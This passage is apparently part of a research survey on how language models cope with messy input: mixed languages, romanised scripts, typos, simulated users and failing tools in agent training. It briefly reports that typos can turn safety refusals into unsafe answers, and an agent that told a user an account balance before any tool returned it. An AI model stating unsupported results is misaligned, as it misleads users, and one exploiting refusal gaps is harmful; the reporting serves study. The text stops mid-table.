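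Shaham and colleagues found only a weak correlation, 0.22, between a language's share of the pretraining text and how well tuning in that language carried over to other languages. This doesn't contradict the table, which shows how well a model answers in a language, not how useful that language is for training. The study's test languages were also all among the 50 most common in PaLM 2's pretraining data.

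The script of the added languages also matters. When Shimabucoro and colleagues added only French and Spanish to Aya's English data, the model's average rating in Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Chinese fell from 3.48 to 3.33. When they added only Japanese and Chinese, it rose from 3.40 to 3.63, and the ratings in Arabic and Korean also improved. The fall is probably chance, since the ratings after English-only tuning varied by about as much between experiments, but the rise is more convincing. In mathematics, however, French and Spanish data worked slightly better.

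### Scripts that the tokenizer cuts into pieces

Developers build a tokenizer's limited vocabulary mostly from text in common languages, so the Qwen3 tokenizer splits Telugu and Tamil almost into single characters. The earlier finding that tuned models tolerate unusual tokenization came from testing in English. Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the test in 27 languages on six benchmarks in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (July 2026), changing only where the text was split into tokens.

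| Tuned model | Normal score | Relative drop, random cuts | Relative drop, single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 64.7 | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74.4 | 9.9% | 20.9% |

The losses vary widely between languages, which the averages don't show. In one check, Ghosh and Jyothi used only random cuts that made the text at most 5 percent longer in tokens, to rule out length as the cause of the losses. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions barely changed in English (88.0 to 87.9) or Chinese (86.9 to 86.7), but it fell from 66.9 to 62.5 in Hindi and from 78.9 to 71.1 in Hungarian. They conclude that models are more sensitive to random cuts in languages whose text the tokenizer normally cuts into more pieces.

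The main comparison leaves out nine languages, including Bengali, Tamil and Telugu, because Qwen's normal tokenization already splits them almost into single characters. Splitting Telugu text into tokens at random lowered Qwen's accuracy only from 42.7 to 41.0. This small drop doesn't show that Qwen is robust, because the model already does badly on normal Telugu text and there is little left to split.

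Ghosh and Jyothi also tried training as a remedy. They tuned Qwen3 8B on 1,116 English questions, each repeated 30 times with different tokenizations. Accuracy across all the languages rose from 78.3 to 81.8 with normal tokenization and from 71.8 to 74.8 with random tokenization. Tuning on 30 normally tokenized copies of each question gave 81.2 and 73.7, so varying the tokenization added about a point when the test text was randomly tokenized. Training in English therefore helped users of other languages, but the relative drop caused by random tokenization stayed at just under 9 percent.

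### Two languages in one message

Linguists call mixing languages within a conversation code-switching. In *Lost in the Mix*, Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Claude replace nouns in English test questions with Arabic, German, French or Chinese ones, and tested eight tuned models, all of which lost accuracy. Llama 8B fell from 59 percent to between 48 and 52 percent, and Llama 70B fell from 70 percent to 66 or 67 percent. Replacing a fifth of the words at random lowered accuracy about as much as replacing nouns grammatically.

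Adding English words to text in another language often raised scores instead. Mistral 7B scored 35 percent on Arabic questions and 48 percent when some of the nouns were in English. The customer in Delhi is mixing languages in this more favourable direction. The results make more sense if a model does better when it knows more of the words well. If mixing itself confused the models, scores should have fallen in both directions.

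A warning in the prompt that the text mixes languages raised Qwen 72B's score on English with Chinese nouns from 65 to 72 percent, but lowered Llama 70B's from 67 to 50. Mohamed and colleagues then tuned Llama 8B on about 14,600 examples that required it to produce mixed sentences, and this recovered 3 or 4 points. They didn't train a second model on unmixed sentences, so the gain may not come from the mixing.

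In *Beyond Bilingual Transfer*, Asano, Baek and Yamasaki (2026) tuned the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on 200,000 reading-comprehension examples, either with the sentences of each example in different languages or with each example in one language. Mixing languages within examples raised average accuracy on a reading test by between 0.4 and 5.2 points. But the unmixed set was ordered by language, starting with English, so shuffling the examples might have given some of the same gain. Gains on a second, smaller model were less consistent. Each test question was also in a single language, so the experiment shows that mixed training data can help people who don't mix languages, but not how much it helps those who do.

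### Hindi in Latin letters

Romanised text, in which a language with its own script is written in Latin letters, is common. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) studied WhatsApp messages that pregnant women, mothers and caregivers had sent to an Indian health organization. Romanised text made up 83 percent of the Hindi messages and 73 percent of the Telugu ones. Models had to sort messages into emergencies, non-emergencies and those with too little information. On a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, the five best models scored 1 to 8 points lower on romanised messages than on native-script ones. Sarvam, a model built for Indian languages, scored nearly 7 points lower on the romanised messages.

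People who write in different scripts may also write about different things, or make more typing errors. To rule out these explanations, the researchers had GPT-4o translate 453 English health prompts into both scripts. The romanised versions still scored 5.4 points lower on average, although they contained no human typing errors.

The models seem to understand more of a romanised message than their decisions suggest. The four best models called 25.2 percent of romanised non-emergencies too vague to judge, compared with 12.8 percent of those in native script. They sometimes did so while correctly describing what the user wanted. They recognised emergencies almost equally often in both scripts. When GPT-4o first converted the romanised messages to native script, Qwen3's score rose from 70.5 to 78.0, close to its 78.2 on messages originally in native script. GPT-4o may also have corrected some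 spelling, which would raise the score too.

Converting romanised text to native script is worth doing only if the conversion is accurate. In *5-Dialects-BN* (2026), a rule-based converter for Bangla dialects got 14 to 21 percent of characters wrong, and models did no better with its output than with the romanised text. Models did better with native script than with romanised text in all 19 combinations of model and method, some of which included fine-tuning. Romanised Bangla takes fewer tokens on average than native Bangla, so the splitting of romanised words into many tokens can't fully explain the gap.

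Romanised text also keeps most of the meaning. *One Script Instead of Hundreds?* (2026) compares encoder models pretrained on romanised text with others pretrained on native script. The romanised models scored only 0.5 to 1.3 percent lower on average. A model that has read enough romanised text apparently handles it almost as well as native script, so deployed models do worse on it mainly because their training data contains too little of it.

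Correcting the spelling of English training data does nothing for a user who writes in another language, such as Hindi, however well-formed the request. Cleaning can also create gaps in language coverage through language filters. Kew and colleagues kept only examples whose language a classifier had identified with a confidence of at least 0.8, and a message half in English and half in romanised Hindi could easily fall below that threshold. A developer with customers in Delhi should exempt such messages from the filter and write good answers to a few hundred of them. That number is a guess based on experiments with standard scripts, and it applies only if the base model can already process Hindi.

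## Training on real users' messages versus model-written ones

A developer who wants to train an assistant on messages like "meri flight Tuesday ko kar do" can collect them from real users or have a model write them. Model-written messages are cheaper, and the developer can specify any mixture of languages and mistakes. But they prepare the assistant for its users only if they resemble what people type in the ways that matter, and other features may matter more than spelling.

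### How people write to chatbots

Most messages contain no spelling mistakes. *WaLLM* (2025), a study of people using a general-purpose chatbot on WhatsApp, found spelling errors in 9 percent of free-form queries. It also classed 11 percent of a sample of questions as ambiguous because they lacked context or had spelling errors. *PromptSet* (2024) estimates that about one in eight of the prompts programmers write into their code contains a typo. The researchers corrected that estimate by hand because only 33 to 40 percent of the errors their spelling checker flagged were real, even after they removed likely names and code terms. Automatic error counts for chat logs are probably too high for the same reason.

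At these rates, noisy training is worthwhile only if it has almost no downside. For the code models, it helped overall only if about two thirds of prompts were messy.

Users write in languages other than English more often than they misspell words. According to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), only 46 percent of WildChat conversations are in English. Mixing languages within one message may be much rarer. In *Beyond Bilingual* (2026), a study of chatbot conversations in four languages, only 1.6 to 3.2 percent of user messages were mixed, and people mostly switched languages between messages. Those percentages represent just 13 mixed messages, so the rate could be quite different among customers in Delhi. People who mix languages seldom say which one they want in reply. *OLA* (2026) examined 335 WildChat conversations that mix Korean and English, and only 45 of them specified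 the language of the answer.

Many companies have transcripts of real customers talking to human staff, but these can be the wrong data to train a chatbot on because people write differently to chatbots. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhang and Yu (2025) had a Claude model rate both kinds of message. Messages to human agents scored 14.5 percent higher for politeness and 5.3 percent higher for grammar. The two kinds didn't differ significantly in how informative or clear they were.

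### How simulated users write

Model-written users differ from real ones much more. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, collected about 1,000 real English conversations in which someone worked on a single task for at least four turns, and had several models play users with the same tasks. The table shows some of their results. The words per message are derived from their averages, and the reading grade is the number of years of American schooling a text supposedly requires.

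| User | Words per conversation | Words per message | Reading grade | Grammar error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 150 | 21 | 11.4 | 9.2 |
| UserLM | 90 | 12 | 10.1 | 10.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 418 | 60 | 6.8 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 3 | 309 | 72 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 659 | 131 | 9.3 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5.2 with a detailed persona | 2,102 | 300 | 12.1 | 6.5 |

UserLM was fine-tuned on the user's side of WildChat, while the other models are ordinary assistants told to play a user. All the role-playing assistants wrote far more than real people, and GPT-4o-mini and Gemma also made less than a third as many errors as real people did. GPT-5.2 came close to the real error rate, but its messages were six times as long as real ones, so a simulator can match users' error rate and still imitate them poorly. UserLM's messages were too short, partly because the researchers followed its developers' advice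 and rejected any message longer than 25 words.

Oddly, the real messages have a higher reading grade than most of the simulated ones, as if they were more sophisticated. Missing punctuation may be the reason. The usual formula is

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

A 30-word passage that averages 1.4 syllables per word has a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 4.8 if it is written as three sentences. If the writer leaves out the full stops, it counts as one sentence and the grade rises to 12.6.

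The simulated users also praised the assistant much more often than real users did and volunteered more about themselves. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) used a Gemini model to label 238,636 follow-up messages from real users in WildChat. The model classed 14.2 percent as criticism and 1.3 percent as praise.

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared how real and simulated users behaved and deliberately ignored wording. A model described how the user in each conversation made requests, gave background, responded and so on. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between real and simulated conversations. On writing tasks, the divergence between two sets of real users was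 0.02. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 22 role-playing models, diverged from real users by 0.47. UserLM did better at 0.41, though it had been trained on some of the same conversations. The models imitated people's requests and background information fairly well, but not their communication style or conversational moves.

In a preliminary test, a small Qwen base model imitated writers better than its post-trained version did. That fits the earlier finding that tuned models keep writing like a good assistant whatever the input. This habit helps them answer messy messages but makes it harder for them to write such messages themselves.

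### Rewriting messages into several styles

Zhang and Yu tested whether model-written variety can make up for a lack of real messages to chatbots in the training data. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to recognize what a customer wants, using 13,000 opening messages that customers had sent to human agents. Claude rewrote each message in a terse style and in a polished one. In their example, a polite request for help with a trip became "paris next month. flights hotels?" They tested the model on 1,357 real messages to chatbots.

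Training on only the terse versions lowered accuracy by a relative 2.6 percent compared with training on the originals, and training on only the polished ones lowered it by 1.8 percent. Training on all three versions together raised it by 2.9 percent, the only change the paper marks as statistically significant. Zhang and Yu conclude that variety of style matters more than matching the style of the test messages. However, the combined set was three times as large as the others, and they didn't train on three copies of the originals to rule out the effect of extra training.

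The failure of the terse versions is more surprising, because they were supposed to look like chatbot messages. Perhaps Claude's imitation of a careless customer doesn't match how real ones write, or the rewriting removed words that revealed the customer's purpose. Accuracy also fell by 1.9 percent when Claude polished the incoming test messages to resemble those sent to human agents. Correcting typos had worked much better, presumably because it changes less of the message.

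### An experiment that changed only the simulated user

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, by Joseph Suh, Ayush Raj and colleagues, provides the best evidence on real messages. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen assistant by reinforcement learning in conversation with different simulated users. Two judge models scored each conversation, which lasted up to five turns, from 0 to 10 for how well the assistant served the user's purpose, which was shown to the judges but not to the assistant. The training algorithm ran five conversations from the same starting point and made the assistant's replies in the higher-scoring ones more likely.

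All the simulators came from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and each received a summary of what a real WildChat user had wanted. The team compared four versions:

- **Role-play:** the model followed instructions to act as a user and wrote every message.
- **Real openings:** the first message came from WildChat, and the model role-played the rest.
- **Personas:** the same, but the instructions varied. Some called for an impatient user, one who goes off on tangents or one who types carelessly.
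- **Fine-tuned:** the first message was again real, and a model fine-tuned on real users' messages from about 269,000 WildChat conversations wrote the rest.

In this design, the assistant always wrote its own answers, and the same judges scored them. This avoids a problem with most comparisons of real and synthetic data, in which the answers differ along with the prompts.

In the main test, 283 people worked on a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two assistants side by side. They chose the better reply at each turn, for at least five turns, and the conversation continued from that reply. The assistant trained against the role-playing model won 50.6 percent of comparisons with the initial assistant, so the training produced no noticeable improvement for users. The assistant trained against the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1 percent of comparisons with the initial assistant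 (95 percent confidence interval 54.3 to 61.8) and 57.3 percent with the one trained against the role-playing model.

The team also tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from WildChat that they had kept out of training. Each request comes with a checklist of about 11 points, and three other judge models decided which points a reply satisfied. An assistant won a comparison if it satisfied more points, and a tie counted as half a win.

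| Trained with | Wins over the initial assistant | Checklist points satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Initial assistant | – | 51.1% |
| Role-play | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Real openings | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Personas | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 68.4% | 61.5% |
| Real conversations, no simulator | 67.9% | 61.0% |

For the last row, the team gave the assistant the beginning of a real conversation and rewarded only its next reply. This worked as well as the fine-tuned simulator, so a developer with good chat logs may not need a simulator. However, WildBench gives this method an advantage because the benchmark also tests a single reply to a real conversation. In full simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored slightly higher. The team didn't include the simulator-free assistant in the study with people.

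When the simulator only role-played personas, switching to a newer, larger model with 32 billion parameters gave no significant improvement. Fine-tuned simulators did benefit from size, and the assistant trained with a 32-billion-parameter one won 75.0 percent of comparisons with the initial assistant.

### Fitting the training partner

The researchers also tested each assistant with simulators it hadn't trained with. The table shows the training judges' scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

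| Assistant | Tested with role-play | Tested with the fine-tuned simulator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 68.5 | 60.9 | 7.6 |
| Trained with role-play | 88.5 | 72.9 | 15.6 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 | 6.2 |

The difference resembles a robustness gap, where cooperative users correspond to clean inputs and realistic users to noisy ones. Training with role-play doubled the gap, but it also raised the score with realistic users by 12 points, much as instruction tuning had raised scores on misspelt questions. However, the people in the study saw no such improvement. The scores come from the same judges used to train the assistants, so the 12-point gain may mostly reflect those judges' preferences.

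Training with the fine-tuned simulator, by contrast, did not lower the assistant's performance with cooperative users. Its advantage grew as conversations with realistic users got longer, because their later messages were harder to deal with. The assistant also outscored the persona-trained one, 82.8 to 76.8, with a second simulator built from people's conversations with newer GPT models. This makes it less likely that the assistant had just learned the quirks of the simulator it was trained with.

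### Was it the spelling?

The intermediate versions give some idea of which kind of realism helped. Replacing the model-written opening with a real user's raised the checklist score by 3.0 points, and replacing the role-played follow-ups with the fine-tuned simulator's raised it by another 4.9. Adding personas to the version with real openings raised the score by only 1.1 points, and in a direct comparison the persona-trained assistant won 51.0 percent of the time, which could be chance.

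The personas are the closest thing in the experiment to artificial typos. The careless typist's instructions called for errors in roughly one word in five, with "can u fix ths" as an example. Even the standard role-play instructions included a note that users might misspell words. Instructing a cooperative model to make mistakes evidently didn't turn it into a realistic user. But this is an indirect test, because only some conversations had the careless typist, and Suh and colleagues didn't train an assistant with that persona alone.

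Simulators tended to produce better assistants when their messages were closer to real ones in meaning and length, and when they ended conversations at more realistic points. Similar capitalization and word length didn't predict better assistants. The role-playing models almost never ended a conversation, whereas the fine-tuned simulator usually stopped when the real user had. Its typo rate was also the closest to real users', so the experiment can't rule out that spelling contributed.

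Broad differences in goals can't explain the results, because every simulator received summaries of the same users' purposes. Real users still differ from role-played ones in what they leave out, how patient they are and when they change their minds, and training on their messages exposes the assistant to all these differences at once. To isolate the effect of spelling, researchers could correct the typos in the fine-tuned simulator's messages and repeat the training. If the new assistant did equally well with real users, developers could clean up the spelling in real conversations without making the assistant worse with real users.

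The results across tasks fit better with the assistant learning to follow what a user wants over several turns than with it mainly learning to read misspelt requests. The fine-tuned simulator's advantage over plain role-play was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 points on the checklist, followed by role-playing games and editing. It wasn't statistically significant for mathematics or coding. Typos hurt mathematics most in the MulTypo tests, so an assistant that had mainly learned to handle misspellings should have improved there too. The study with people covered only writing, so it tested the kind of task where real messages help most.

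### How large is the benefit?

A second experiment found a much smaller advantage for realistic follow-ups, 0.8 percentage points compared with 5.1 in the first. Naous and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen assistant in a similar way, with real opening messages and 4-billion-parameter simulators. The assistant satisfied 28.8 percent of WildBench checklist points before training, 39.8 percent after training with a role-playing simulator, and 40.6 percent after training with a simulator fine-tuned on real messages. In the first experiment, an assistant of the same size reached 37.8 percent with real openings and role-play, and 42.9 percent with the fine-tuned simulator.

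Naous and colleagues describe their findings as consistent with the earlier ones. The effect is in the same direction but smaller, which might be because they rewarded each reply instead of the whole conversation, or because they used smaller simulators. Their best result, 41.4 percent, came from a simulator that also rated the assistant's replies from the user's point of view. Choosing a better simulator added at most 2 points, compared with 11 for training against any simulator.

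Both teams worked with assistants far smaller than the leading models of 2026. A stronger assistant may already cope with vague follow-ups and impatient users, in which case realistic training would add less. Or it might learn more from each conversation. Neither study shows which would happen.

Fine-tuned simulators have their own weakness, which Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Controllable User Simulation*. They point out that a label taken from a whole conversation depends partly on what the old assistant did. Suppose customers buy product A 80 percent of the time when an assistant recommends it and product B 20 percent of the time, and the old assistant recommended each equally often. Half of the logged conversations then end in a purchase. A simulator that draws "buys" or "doesn't buy" from those logs will buy half the time even if a new assistant always recommends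 product A, whereas real customers would buy 80 percent of the time.

Suh and colleagues also summarized users' purposes from whole conversations, so the summaries may reflect some of the old assistant's failings. This would make the fine-tuned simulator less realistic, so it probably doesn't explain why the assistant trained with that simulator did better with real people.

### Removing real chats from a training recipe

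*Tulu 3* tests the value of real messages more directly, by leaving WildChat out of the instruction-tuning data. It reports a "small but noticeable degradation on most skills", most clearly on AlpacaEval's open-ended requests. Like the simulator experiments, this suggests that real conversations help most with open-ended tasks.

But model-written prompts also helped. When the developers left out the prompts based on fictional personas, scores fell on mathematics, coding and following precise instructions, the skills those prompts were meant to teach. *Tulu 3* supports using both kinds. It doesn't show that a real prompt is more useful than a synthetic one, because the developers removed WildChat without replacing it with the same number of model-written chats. Scores generally rose with more data, so part of the loss may come from the smaller training set. Removing WildChat also removed its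 subjects, languages and answers, along with any typos, and any of these could have contributed to the loss.

### The cost of imperfect messages in medicine

Small imperfections in a patient's message can change a model's medical advice. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) took patients' questions from Reddit and from a set of cancer cases written by GPT-4. They altered each in nine ways that shouldn't affect treatment, such as adding typos or extra spaces, removing the patient's gender, or making the tone more anxious or dramatic. They then asked four models, including GPT-4 and a specialized medical model, whether the patient should manage the problem at home, visit a clinician or receive further resources.

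Typos made the advice about home management change 7.0 percent more often, extra spaces 6.4 percent, anxious language 9.8 percent, and dramatic language 12.9 percent. On the same question, dramatic language also made the models recommend less care 6.5 percent more often. For typos, that increase was 1.0 percent, which isn't statistically significant, although typos did slightly increase the number of patients wrongly advised to manage at home. With extra spaces, the models made about 7 percent more errors for women than for men.

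The results for typos and spaces are more reliable because a script made those changes. A small Llama model rewrote the messages in an anxious or dramatic tone, and it may have altered a medically relevant detail. It also made them longer, with the dramatic Reddit questions going from an average of 175 words to 193. All four models are also old now. Still, tone appears to matter at least as much as spelling, and a spelling corrector wouldn't change it. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that models changed their treatment recommendations more than clinicians did in response to gender and style, though clinicians weren't perfectly consistent either.

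In an interview with MIT News, Gourabathina suggested a connection with training. Developers often train and test such models on medical exam questions, then use them for quite different tasks, such as judging how serious a case is. Exam questions are tidy and impersonal, so a model trained on them would have little practice ignoring a patient's tone. This is plausible, but Gourabathina and colleagues didn't train any models, so they couldn't test whether training on patients' own messages would make the advice more stable.

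Typos can also affect whether a model refuses a harmful request. In *Can Typos Cause Harm?*, Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) made small, realistic changes to harmful questions and found that several open models became less consistent, with some refusals turning into unsafe answers and some unsafe answers into refusals. A developer who tests safety only on neatly written requests could therefore misjudge how often a deployed model refuses. Since all the questions were harmful, the experiment doesn't show how often typos make a model refuse a harmless one.

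## Agents trained on clean tool outputs, and agents trained on failing ones

An agent that changes a flight may read only two or three messages from the customer, but it reads a tool's output after every call it makes. Much of the messy input it receives therefore comes from software, such as a booking system that times out, a record with half its fields missing, or a login that has expired. Correcting the customer's spelling doesn't fix these problems. Developers usually train agents in simulated environments where the tools work, so an agent can finish training without encountering a failure it didn't cause.

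### How developers make and clean tool trajectories

Outside coding, few records of agents at work exist, so developers have models generate most of them. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* describes a pipeline for general tool use:

1. From a short description of a field such as travel, models design more than 60 tools, a database and the code that connects them. Unit tests and a debugging agent check the code.
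2. The pipeline picks a chain of tools in which each has the inputs it needs and fills the database so that the chain works. It then writes a task, a user profile and criteria for success.
3. An agent attempts the task. The developers filter the attempts as described earlier, leaving failed calls and badly formatted turns in the context but out of the loss.

The developers have a good reason to keep the tools reliable, since faulty tools would produce label noise. If the database becomes inconsistent, for example, a correct call can fail, and the agent loses the reward it should have received.

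The masking in the last step amounts to the loss

loss = − Σ over turns t of mₜ · log P(aₜ | hₜ)

where aₜ is what the agent writes at turn t, hₜ is everything before it, and mₜ is 0 for an excluded turn and 1 for any other. In the earlier example of a rebooking call with a badly formatted date, that call has m = 0, while the corrected call and the confirmation have m = 1. The error message is still part of h when the model learns the corrected call. If the developers had deleted the failed call and its error message, the corrected call would look like a first call, and the example would teach nothing about recovery.

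When the tools work, though, the errors in a trajectory are the agent's own, and the agent should respond by changing the call. A timeout isn't caused by a mistake in the call, so the agent should usually send it again unchanged. An agent that has learned only to change its call after an error could make a correct call wrong.

### One timeout, two agents

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an agent giving up when a tool fails. The agent, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, had learned to use tools by reinforcement learning on clean data. A user asks for an account balance and supplies a token, a string that works like a password. The agent correctly calls the balance tool with that token, but the test program intercepts the call and returns a timeout message. The agent then tells the user there was an issue and asks for the token again. It scores zero because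 it already had a valid token.

An agent that retries the same call after the timeout would get full credit. The two agents behave identically until the timeout, so a test with working tools wouldn't show the difference between them.

The scorer checks only whether an agent makes the right call, not whether what it tells the user is true. When the tools worked, the first agent wrote the correct call and then, in the same reply, told the user that the balance was $1000, before any tool had returned a figure. The scorer counted this as a success.

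Retrying is safe here because looking up a balance changes nothing. If a call to move a flight times out, the airline may have changed the booking before the connection failed, so a careful agent would check the booking before retrying. In this test, that check would probably score zero because the next turn is scored against the original call.

Agents also have to persist for more than one turn. The same agent recovered from a single timeout in 47.7 percent of tasks, but in only 14.6 percent when the timeout could recur up to three times.

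### What 22 kinds of disturbance cost

*AgentRobustBench* starts from 199 tasks taken from five existing benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues altered them in 22 ways, each based on a fault reported in real agent software or on published research, to produce 3,522 altered tasks. They tested 21 models on these tasks: OpenAI's o4-mini and open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including two they had trained themselves.

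| What changes | Kinds | Example | Usual loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 4 | Typos in the request, a rephrased tool description | Under 5 |
| Choice of tools | 6 | A second tool with the same name | 10 to 20 |
| Names and descriptions of rival tools | 6 | A costly tool with "Budget" in its name | About 40 |
| Errors while running | 6 | A timeout on the first call | About 30 |

The small loss for wording is an average over typos and three kinds of rephrasing. Typos alone lowered scores by 3 to 13 points, depending on the model, with a drop of 9 for o4-mini. Rephrasing mostly had little or no effect.

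The 40-point loss from misleading names and descriptions overstates the problem. In four of the six kinds, the user asks for something cheap or fast, and the agent has to read the descriptions to see which of two similar tools qualifies. o4-mini lost only 10 to 16 points on these. In the other two kinds, the correct tool has an abbreviated name, and o4-mini lost about 60 points. In one published example, the user asks for the capital of Brazil, and the agent can choose between "country_info.capital" and "cou_info.cap". The test counts only the second as correct, although nothing in the request favours it, so part of the loss on these two kinds looks like label noise in the test.

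Larger models weren't reliably better at recovering from errors. Errors lowered Qwen3's score by 29 points at 8 billion parameters, 25 at 14 billion and 38 at 32 billion. LoopTool, a family of models with extra training in tool use, lost 30 points at 8 billion and 40 at 32 billion. These results don't cover the much larger leading models of 2026.

### Five versions of a 3-billion-parameter model

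The most useful comparison in *AgentRobustBench* is between five versions of one small model, Qwen2.5-3B. The first is the instruct model, which its developer had already tuned as a general assistant. The second adds reinforcement learning on about 4,000 clean tool-use examples, and the third uses supervised training instead. For the fourth and fifth, Zhou and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning, first with all of the examples altered and then with about half. The idea of altering the examples comes from domain randomization in robotics.

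The altered examples covered the 16 kinds of disturbance that a developer can write into a prompt, such as typos and rival tools. They didn't include runtime errors, because no tool runs during this training, so the runtime errors in the test were new to every version. In the table, the noisy score is the clean score minus the published gap.

| Training | Clean score | Noisy score, runtime errors | Gap | 95% interval for the gap |
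|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | 60.8 | 37.1 | 23.7 | 16.4 to 31.0 |
| Clean supervised tuning | 59.8 | 2.1 | 57.7 | 50.9 to 64.5 |
| Clean reinforcement learning | 63.8 | 32.3 | 31.5 | 24.4 to 38.6 |
| The same, all examples altered | 64.3 | 41.2 | 23.1 | 16.0 to 30.2 |
| The same, half altered | 65.8 | 42.6 | 23.2 | 16.0 to 30.4 |

Clean reinforcement learning raised the model's score by 3 points when the tools worked and lowered it by about 5 points when they failed. Training on altered examples returned the gap between the two scores to about the instruct model's level and raised both scores above the instruct model's. Zhou and colleagues describe this as closing about 27 percent of the gap, which is correct relative to the model trained with clean reinforcement learning. The altered examples seem to have prevented a loss and added some general ability, more than they taught the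 model a new tolerance for errors.

The intervals are wide because there are only 199 tasks, and the intervals for the instruct model and for clean reinforcement learning overlap. If the two estimates were independent, the 8-point difference between their gaps would be uncertain by about 10 points either way. A paired test could be more precise because both models did the same tasks, but the paper reports paired tests only for the two versions with altered examples. Those two versions did better than clean reinforcement learning, and chance is an unlikely explanation (p < 0.001). The intervals also cover only the choice of tasks, and results might differ between training runs, but each version seems to come from a single run.

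Altering half the examples worked as well against runtime errors as altering all of them, and gave a slightly higher score on clean tasks. Unlike the code models, this model improved on both clean and noisy tasks.

### Did the supervised model ever see a second turn?

The drop after supervised tuning is by far the largest effect in the table. A developer who tested only with working tools would have missed it, because that score fell by just one point. Clean data alone does not explain the drop, since the model trained with reinforcement learning on clean data still scored 32.

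Zhou and colleagues describe the supervised model only as the supervised counterpart of the reinforcement-learning model on the same backbone, so it is unclear whether its training began from the base model or the instruct model. If it began from the base model, its noisy score may not have fallen from 37 during training.

The model's training data may also have lacked examples of continuing after a tool's reply. The test counts a recovery only if the agent makes another call after the error. If the training examples all ended with the first call, they would not have taught the model to make a second one, whatever the tool returned. The scores for individual errors fit this explanation. The supervised model scored between 1.0 and 3.5 percent on all six, while the instruct model ranged from 19 to 54 percent. A model that had only become worse at interpreting errors would probably still have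 coped with some of them.

A simple check would be to give the supervised model a successful tool result in a task that needs two calls. If it also stopped after that result, its problem would be taking a second turn rather than handling errors, and longer training examples would fix it even if every tool call in them succeeded.

The difference between the two clean models also fits the earlier finding that supervised training erases more of a model's existing abilities than reinforcement learning does. In this case, supervised training may have erased the instruct model's tendency to continue after an error.

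### Which errors should an agent retry?

Zhou and colleagues' detailed results suggest that the type of runtime error matters more than they say. They write that it matters little compared with the choice of model. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which each version made the right call after the error.

| Error | Instruct model | Clean supervised | Clean reinforcement learning | All examples altered |
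|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 54.3 | 3.5 | 47.7 | 54.8 |
| Server error | 39.7 | 2.0 | 33.7 | 47.2 |
| Unreadable response | 54.3 | 2.5 | 56.8 | 59.3 |
| Response in the wrong format | 35.7 | 2.5 | 38.2 | 45.2 |
| Too many requests | 19.1 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 19.1 |
| Invalid credentials | 19.6 | 1.0 | 10.6 | 21.6 |

Nearly every model struggles with the last two errors, including o4-mini, which recovered from 7.0 and 9.5 percent of them but from 62.3 percent of timeouts. Retrying immediately also makes the least sense for these two. It is sensible to wait when a service has received too many requests. If the service rejects the user's credentials as invalid or expired, asking the user for new ones is a good reply, but the test scores it as a failure.

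These two errors account for about three quarters of the drop in the noisy score after clean reinforcement learning. On the other four errors, the model with clean reinforcement learning averaged 44.1 percent, compared with 46.0 percent for the instruct model, so the evidence that clean training damaged this model's ability to recover is weak. The evidence that altered examples help is stronger, because the model trained on them averaged 51.6 percent on the same four errors.

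The kinds of failure help explain this. Each agent made 1,194 attempts across the six errors. The agent trained with clean reinforcement learning failed 808 times. It made no second call in 380 of those attempts and a wrong one in 428, typically the same call with a slightly changed argument. The agent trained with altered examples failed 702 times, with no second call in about 240 attempts and a wrong one in about 460. It therefore made about 140 more second calls than the first agent, and 52 percent of its second calls were correct, compared with 47 percent. These counts fit Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that altered examples made the agent more persistent. But the test always rewards persistence, so it can't show whether the agent also learned when to stop.

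A further experiment tested whether training on one kind of disturbance helps with another, and by how much. The team trained one model only on altered wording and extra tools, then tested it on misleading names and descriptions. It scored 23.0 percent, compared with 18.8 percent for the model with clean reinforcement learning. A model that also trained on misleading descriptions, with the same number of examples, scored 30.3 percent. Roughly a third of the benefit carried over to disturbances the model hadn't seen in training.

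### Adding noise to a large agent's training

Developers can also make tools fail while the agent trains. The developers of LongCat, a 560-billion-parameter model, did this during reinforcement learning in many simulated environments. They added noise such as ambiguous user instructions, tool failures and partial tool results. They kept every task solvable, because otherwise the agent would lose reward for reasonable behaviour. They started with mild noise and made it harder and more varied as the agent coped with it.

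The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* compares the model before reinforcement learning to versions trained with and without noise. VitaBench has tasks such as ordering food and booking travel, and Tau2Bench has customer-service tasks for shops, airlines and telephone companies. Each score is an average over four runs.

| Version | VitaBench, clean | VitaBench, noisy | Gap | Tau2Bench, clean | Tau2Bench, noisy | Gap |
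|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 78.8 | 58.8 | 20.0 |
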